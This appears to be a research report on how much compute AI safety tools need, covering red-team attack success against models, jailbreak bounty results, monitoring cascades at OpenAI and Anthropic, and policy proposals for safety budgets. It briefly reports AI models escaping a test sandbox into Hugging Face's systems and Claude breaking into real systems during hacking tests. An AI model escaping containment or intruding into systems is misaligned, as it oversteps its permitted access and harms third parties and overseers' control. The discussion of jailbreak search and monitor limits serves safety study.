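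The most informative comparison was between the 0.5-billion target with the 3-billion judge and the 1.5-billion target with the 7-billion judge. The first judge had about six times as many parameters as its target, and the second had about five times as many. If the size gap were decisive, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second, but its target fooled it about three times sooner. This suggests that a judge good enough for a task might also work for larger targets, which would make b close to zero. But Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and target, too few to separate statistically the effect of the size gap from that of the judge's own ability. The only judge smaller than its target was about as good at the problems as the target was, so the experiments barely test the case that worries safety researchers most, in which the judge is less capable than its target.

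### Attackers weaker than their targets

For red-team models, the gap has a much clearer effect. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, with 29 target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals wouldn't affect the results. Each attacker used four automated methods to try to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. They kept the best method's result for each pair.

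They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The gap is the difference between the two models' scores after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. For the typical target:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

The strongest attacker scored about 62%. The formula gives these success rates for it:

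| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

The success rate depends only on the capability gap between the two models, so a red-team model has to improve as fast as its target to stay equally effective. If both models gain capability from compute at the same rate, the red-team model's compute must grow in proportion to the target's, and b is about 1. A red-team model of fixed size would find fewer failures in each new target, even if the targets' safety training never improved.

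People are also attackers of roughly fixed ability. Panfilov and colleagues modeled a human red-teamer as an attacker with a capability score of 89.8%. Their formula predicts that this person would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable target and 11% against one that scored 95%. The forecast assumes that people attack much as the automated methods do, although people can use what they discover on one request in the next.

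Factors other than capability also affected the results. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their capability scores, probably because of unusually heavy safety training, and later Llama models lost this advantage. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and mathematics, so a specially trained attacker might do better than its size suggests. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, some experiments in the wider literature found that larger targets were harder to red-team if they had been trained on human feedback, others found no relationship with size, and one kind of attack worked more easily on larger models.

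### A small search can look like safety

The number of attempts matters as much as the attacker's strength. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a single attempt almost always fails. The chance of at least one success rises to 40% with 25 attempts and 98% with 200, even though the target is equally unsafe in all three tests.

More attempts can also make up for weaker judgement. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and varied the model that graded its attempts. Finding a working attack was harder than recognising one. A better grader helped when it had to choose a single attempt to submit, but made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted.

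Anthropic's tests of its classifiers show how large a search has to be. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues offered outside red-teamers up to $35,000 to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted a serious failure when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate, calculated from each count.

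| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per thousand queries | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Its replacement, a single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then language model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The replacement's measured rate is less than half the older system's, but the ranges overlap almost completely. If the two systems were equally secure, the replacement would still do this well or better about a quarter of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time if nothing had improved. That is better evidence of progress, although Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the last two systems.

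Even a test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n queries without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 200,000 queries, the limit is 0.015 failures per thousand queries.

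That is above the replacement's measured rate of 0.009. A new system could therefore complete 200,000 queries without a failure and still be no better than the replacement, which would do the same about 17% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the new system's rate is below 0.009 would take about 340,000 queries without a failure.

Real red-teaming provides even less certainty, because the queries aren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on an idea before it works or they give up. The only attack on the replacement that got all eight questions answered took 100 hours to develop, so anyone who stopped after a working week would have missed it. When the bounty programme tested the cascade of two language models, no one found an attack that got every question answered in nearly full detail, but experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a great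 deal of effort, did find attacks that worked across the questions.

The compute an automated search needs depends mainly on how rare a failure the developer wants to rule out. Suppose an attacker model as large as the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter target sends it 340,000 queries, and each model processes 2,000 tokens per query. The search would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.003% of the compute used to train the target. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take 3 billion queries and about 27% of the training compute. A company whose model handles billions of requests might want that much assurance, and it would have to repeat the search whenever it changed the model or its safeguards.

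## How AI companies spend safety compute and how they might divide it

In 2026 OpenAI said the overhead of its new monitoring system was roughly 20%, and Anthropic said safety work used about 6% of its research compute. The percentages have different denominators, so they don't show which company uses more compute for safety. They also don't show whether either company uses enough, because that depends on how fast each safety tool's compute needs grow. Several researchers have proposed ways to divide compute between safety and other work, and most of the proposals would need auditors who can see what a company's chips are doing.

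### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The monitoring system it described in August covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools.

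OpenAI's system is a cascade that starts with activation classifiers, its name for probes, running on every token the model writes. Suspicious cases go to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. They examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. The system pages staff about the most serious alerts, and they then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

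The 20% is a share of the inference compute being monitored, and OpenAI says it varies substantially between workloads. The cascade formula, c₁ + p × c₂, gives a rough estimate of how that compute is divided. Activation classifiers use almost no compute, so the investigators probably account for nearly all of the 20%. If the investigators used as much compute on a case as the target had, the 20% would imply that the system passes them a fifth of the work. If they used five times as much, because they reread the record and reason at length, it would imply that the system passes them only 4%.

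Very few cases turn out to be serious. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them during red-teaming, and no real session reached the highest severity level. The investigators therefore probably use most of their compute to clear harmless work.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. A spokesperson described the cost as part of internal research and said customers wouldn't pay for it. The August estimate may not include monitoring of customers' use of Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced two weeks later.

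The 20% figure also excludes delays. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks to secure its research systems and restarted its largest run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things for AI companies to track: the share of their research that AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems, and what the companies use their compute for. Anthropic published its own numbers as a first example. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

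Anthropic considers this estimate conservative. It leaves out compute for safety classifiers and for any work that improves both safety and capabilities, which probably includes much of the work on reward models. Anthropic also points out that safety research often needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share of compute doesn't measure effort. A large team working on probes could easily use less compute than a small team training dictionaries.

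News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute for research done by AI, which would mean that Anthropic's AI systems use twice as large a share of their research compute for safety as the company does overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, in which case it does not measure safety work.

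Anthropic also reported that one monitor, which checks what AI agents are about to do, blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People read only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

### OpenAI's superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It announced the pledge along with a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

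Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never kept the pledge. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for graphics processors, even though the team's total compute never came close to the promised 20%.

In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI said it was still upholding the commitment and had always meant it for safety work across the company, not just for one team. Under that reading, OpenAI could count classifiers, monitors and safety training that it needed for its products anyway. The pledge didn't define safety work, and OpenAI didn't publish accounts that would let outsiders check whether it was keeping the pledge.

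Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the pledged compute would have shrunk as a share of its total, because 20% of what it had in 2023 is a fixed amount. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, the pledged amount would fall from 20% of the total to 1.25% by the end of the four years, and would average 3.7%. The compute needed for a safety tool with a scaling exponent of 1 would have outgrown the pledged amount.

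### Putting the figures on one scale

| Figure | Share of what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, 20% | Inference compute for the monitored work | Unmonitored work, safety research, delays |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Everything the company bought later |
| Anthropic's safety research, 6% | Research and development compute in one week | Classifiers, work that also improves capabilities |

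Comparing them requires converting each into a share of the company's total compute. A 20% overhead on the work that OpenAI monitors would be 8% of its total compute if that work made up 40% of the total, and 2% if it made up 10%.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that share were exactly 73% and all of it were research and development, safety research would take 4.4% of the total. Classifiers with an overhead of 1% on the remaining 27% would add 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI's monitoring could therefore be a larger or smaller share of its total than Anthropic's safety work is, depending on a number that OpenAI hasn't published. Even with that number, the comparison would be between monitoring at OpenAI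 and mostly research at Anthropic.

### How a safety budget changes as models grow

The table starts with a tool whose compute is 5% of the target's and assumes that its accuracy has to stay the same.

| Scaling exponent b | After the target's compute grows 10 times | After it grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 7.9% | 12.6% |
| 4/3 | 10.8% | 23.2% |

The last row uses the exponent from the earlier rough estimate for building dictionaries that cover every layer. A difference of 0.2 in the exponent has little effect over one generation of models but a large one over several.

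A company can't see these trends in its total safety compute. Suppose one tool uses 4% of the target's compute with b = 0.5, and another uses 1% with b = 1.2. When the target's compute grows tenfold, the first tool's share falls to 1.3% and the second's rises to 1.6%, so the total drops from 5% to 2.9%. If the company assumed the total would keep falling at this rate, it would set aside 1.6% for the next tenfold increase. It would actually need 2.9% again, and 4.1% after another tenfold increase, nearly all of it for the second tool.

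### Spending according to risk

The most natural way to divide a safety budget is to put compute wherever it prevents the most harm. The earlier error formula shows how this would work. For a target of fixed size, suppose that each tool leaves an expected harm of:

h × (F + k ÷ Tˢ)

Here h is the harm if the tool missed every problem, F is its error floor, T is its compute, and k and s describe how compute reduces the rest of the error. Total harm is smallest when one more unit of compute would prevent the same amount of harm whichever tool received it. That unit prevents about h × k × s ÷ Tˢ⁺¹. If two tools have the same k and s = 0.5, but one guards against failures eight times as harmful, that tool should get four times as much compute.

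That expression no longer includes the error floor, so a tool that misses many dangerous failures may warrant no extra compute if nearly all its error is floor, which more compute can't reduce. The company should instead spend its money on better labels or a different tool.

OpenAI says it adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities, working environment and level of risk, but outsiders can't easily check a company's own judgement of risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that third parties assess the risk instead. The government would set a ceiling, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, and companies would decide how to stay below it. A company could then justify monitors that use a lot of compute, or a safer but less efficient model design, because staying below the ceiling would allow it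 to continue its research.

AI Futures Project considers this the best system if governments could run it well, but gives strong reasons to doubt that they could. The assessments are subjective, companies would press assessors to find low risks, and a government could use the ratings to punish a company it disliked. A monthly ceiling also gives companies little reason to fund alignment research whose benefits come years later.

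### A fixed minimum for safety

A minimum share is easier to write into law. AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The companies would have to publish the safety research or donate the compute set aside for it to outside safety organisations.

The publication rule is meant to spare regulators from deciding what counts as safety research. A company could still do capability research with this compute, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. AI Futures Project would start the minimum at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it. It would raise the minimum once the rules seemed to work.

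Under this proposal, safety would take 25 of the 30 points left for research, or 83%, compared with Anthropic's 6%. Gan mentions a more modest 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

AI Futures Project acknowledges that publication could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their production code and algorithms out of it. This is a particular problem for probes and dictionaries, which developers have to train on a specific model's activations. Auditors could approve exceptions to publication, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture. Or they could check private safety research directly and estimate how much it had helped the company's main models.

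A minimum for research doesn't guarantee compute for running the tools, either. A company could publish excellent research on monitors and still run a poor one. A minimum that included running compute could discourage companies from reducing it. Anthropic cut the running compute of its cascade to about an eighth by replacing a small language model with a probe, and under a strict minimum it would have had to use the difference for something else.

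A constant share also matches a tool's needs only if the scaling exponent b is 1. At b = 0.5, the minimum soon becomes far more than the tool needs. At b = 1.2, a tool that starts at 5% of the target's compute needs 25% once the target's compute has grown about 3,000-fold. A single tool would take a long time to reach that share, but a collection of tools would reach it sooner.

AI Futures Project's own main objection is that limiting research to a constant percentage of compute gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to gain it later, when the dangers are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

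### Moving compute out of capability research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, focus on limiting capability research. They illustrate their proposal with invented percentages showing how a hypothetical company divides its compute before and after the change.

| Use (illustration only) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
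| Capability research, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points taken from capability research, 32 go to serving customers and seven each go to classifiers and other research. The classifiers' share grows at almost the same rate as the customers' share, so classifiers would have more conversations to check but hardly any more compute for each one. Their overhead is around 20% both before and after the change, far above the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its newest classifiers. A company with classifiers that efficient could put most of their 11% share into research or into monitoring its own agents.

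Larsen and Dean count compute as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also improves safety. This makes the 20% limit on capability research harder to evade, but it could also leave less compute for some safety tools. For example, a reward model that makes the target both more honest and more useful would compete with ordinary capability research for that 20%.

They roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would cause a one-year delay to the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research. They think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to prepare a more durable policy.

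The limit works only if someone can verify it. Under the proposal, companies would log every job on their chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other rule needs such audits too. If a law required monitors on all internal agents, for example, a company could turn the monitors off on chips the auditor didn't know about.

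Larsen and Dean concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, perhaps by labeling capability research as something else or having an outside firm do it. They believe stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the entire 4% for other research in the "before" column. Auditors could then confirm a large cut in capability research much more reliably than a small increase in safety research.

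### Who should give up the compute

Extra compute for safety has to come from either customers or capability research, and Gan's model compares the two. It starts with a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan assumes that the company's compute doubles every six months and that it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan also assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI during that time, a judgement from an example by AI Futures Project.

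Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. Halving the share for capability research slows progress by 29% at first, but the growth in compute makes up for part of this, and the company finishes only 4.1 months late. The rate at which it learns about safety, compared with the rate at a 5% share, is:

learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The first half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company discovers from models already in use. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by 21%, and raising it from 5% to 14.8% speeds it up by 36%.

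If the compute for safety comes from what customers use, they get less service immediately, but new models arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research instead gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, although the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

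The better source therefore depends on how many of those chips can serve customers afterwards. In Gan's main example, the two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of the compute. If customers could use all the compute freed from capability research, they would have 95%, and taking compute from them would reduce risk by about a third more per unit of lost service. If they could use none of it, taking compute from capability research would be about a third better.

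Anthropic's financial filing supports both possibilities. The company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" but warns that it could be left with equipment that doesn't suit its needs.

The answer also depends on how much compute capability research already uses. Gan finds that if its share is above about 64%, capability research should give up some compute even if customers could use every freed chip. A company that uses at least 73% of its compute for something other than serving paying customers may well be above that threshold, although some of the 73% could go to internal uses other than capability research.

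Cutting the compute for capability research may slow progress by a smaller percentage than the cut itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models AI software progress as proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵. Raising safety's share of research compute from 6% to 25% would leave capability research with 20% less compute. By this formula, progress would slow by about 10% if the amount of labour stayed the same. When AI systems do much of the labour, a cut in compute could also reduce labour, which would slow progress further.

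Gan's best schedule for moving compute from customers to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose about two months' average service. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The schedule puts relatively more compute into safety early on, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. This reasoning applies to research but not to monitoring, since a company can't run next year's monitors in advance.

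These results depend heavily on untested judgements. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, again following AI Futures Project. The model treats safety knowledge as a single stock and does not represent monitors, probes or dictionaries separately. Gan in effect assumes a scaling exponent of 1, because learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount. A constant 5% therefore produces knowledge at a constant rate even while total compute doubles every six months.

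### What more compute would have changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe as of July because they probably had no strong hidden capabilities, severe unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

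The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Evidence missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

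If limited capabilities were the main protection, safety tools had contributed little, and the protection will weaken as models improve. This may already be happening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk low, this time with access to much more of Anthropic's data. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

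With more compute, Anthropic could have strengthened its case by making more attempts to draw out hidden capabilities and running larger red-team searches. More compute would have helped less with ruling out unknown misalignment, because researchers still have too few trustworthy examples of deception to test their detectors on.

Compute helped Anthropic search for security incidents. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases where Claude had broken into real systems. The search left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic found this set only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A larger model reading the original 141,000 transcripts wouldn't have found the fourth case, because it wasn't in them.

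Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

If each transcript contained 20,000 tokens and the model reading them were as large as the hypothetical target model, reading the 9.2 million transcripts would take about 0.4% of the compute used to train the target. Reading all 481 million would take about 21%. The first stage made the wider search practical, but it would never have passed Claude an incident that left none of the expected signs.

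### Setting a safety budget

A company that wants its safety tools to keep up should give each one its own budget, with separate amounts for building, running and research. It should also record each tool's accuracy at a fixed rate of false alarms. After two or three generations of models, it could use these records to roughly estimate each scaling exponent, which it couldn't do from a single figure for all safety spending. A company that does publish a single figure should say what the figure is a share of.

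A company should also run a budget sweep before it abandons a method that seems to fail on larger models. Training the method with 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 times its current compute takes about 14 times as much compute as one normal run. For the fine-tuned monitor estimated earlier, that is less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the target, so there is little reason to skip the sweep. For the dictionary with 16 million latents, it is about 4.5%, so it would make sense to start with smaller targets and move to the largest one only if the results looked promising.

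Finally, a cascade needs spare compute for its later stages. The average share of cases passed on is a poor guide to how much it needs, because that share can rise suddenly when a new model behaves differently, customers start using it in new ways or attackers flood the system. Suppose the second stage has just enough compute for an average day and the number of cases then doubles. Every hour brings two hours of work, so after half an hour new cases face a 30-minute wait, which is OpenAI's entire target for raising an alert. The company would then have to pause the model, let it continue unchecked or raise the threshold for passing cases on, which would weaken the cascade when it had the most to investigate.

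The extra compute can come from work that is easy to interrupt, such as research experiments, if the company decides in advance which jobs to stop. Trained reviewers are harder to add at short notice. At Anthropic, about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts reaches a human reader, so if the number of serious cases rose tenfold, the company would need more reviewers as well as more chips.
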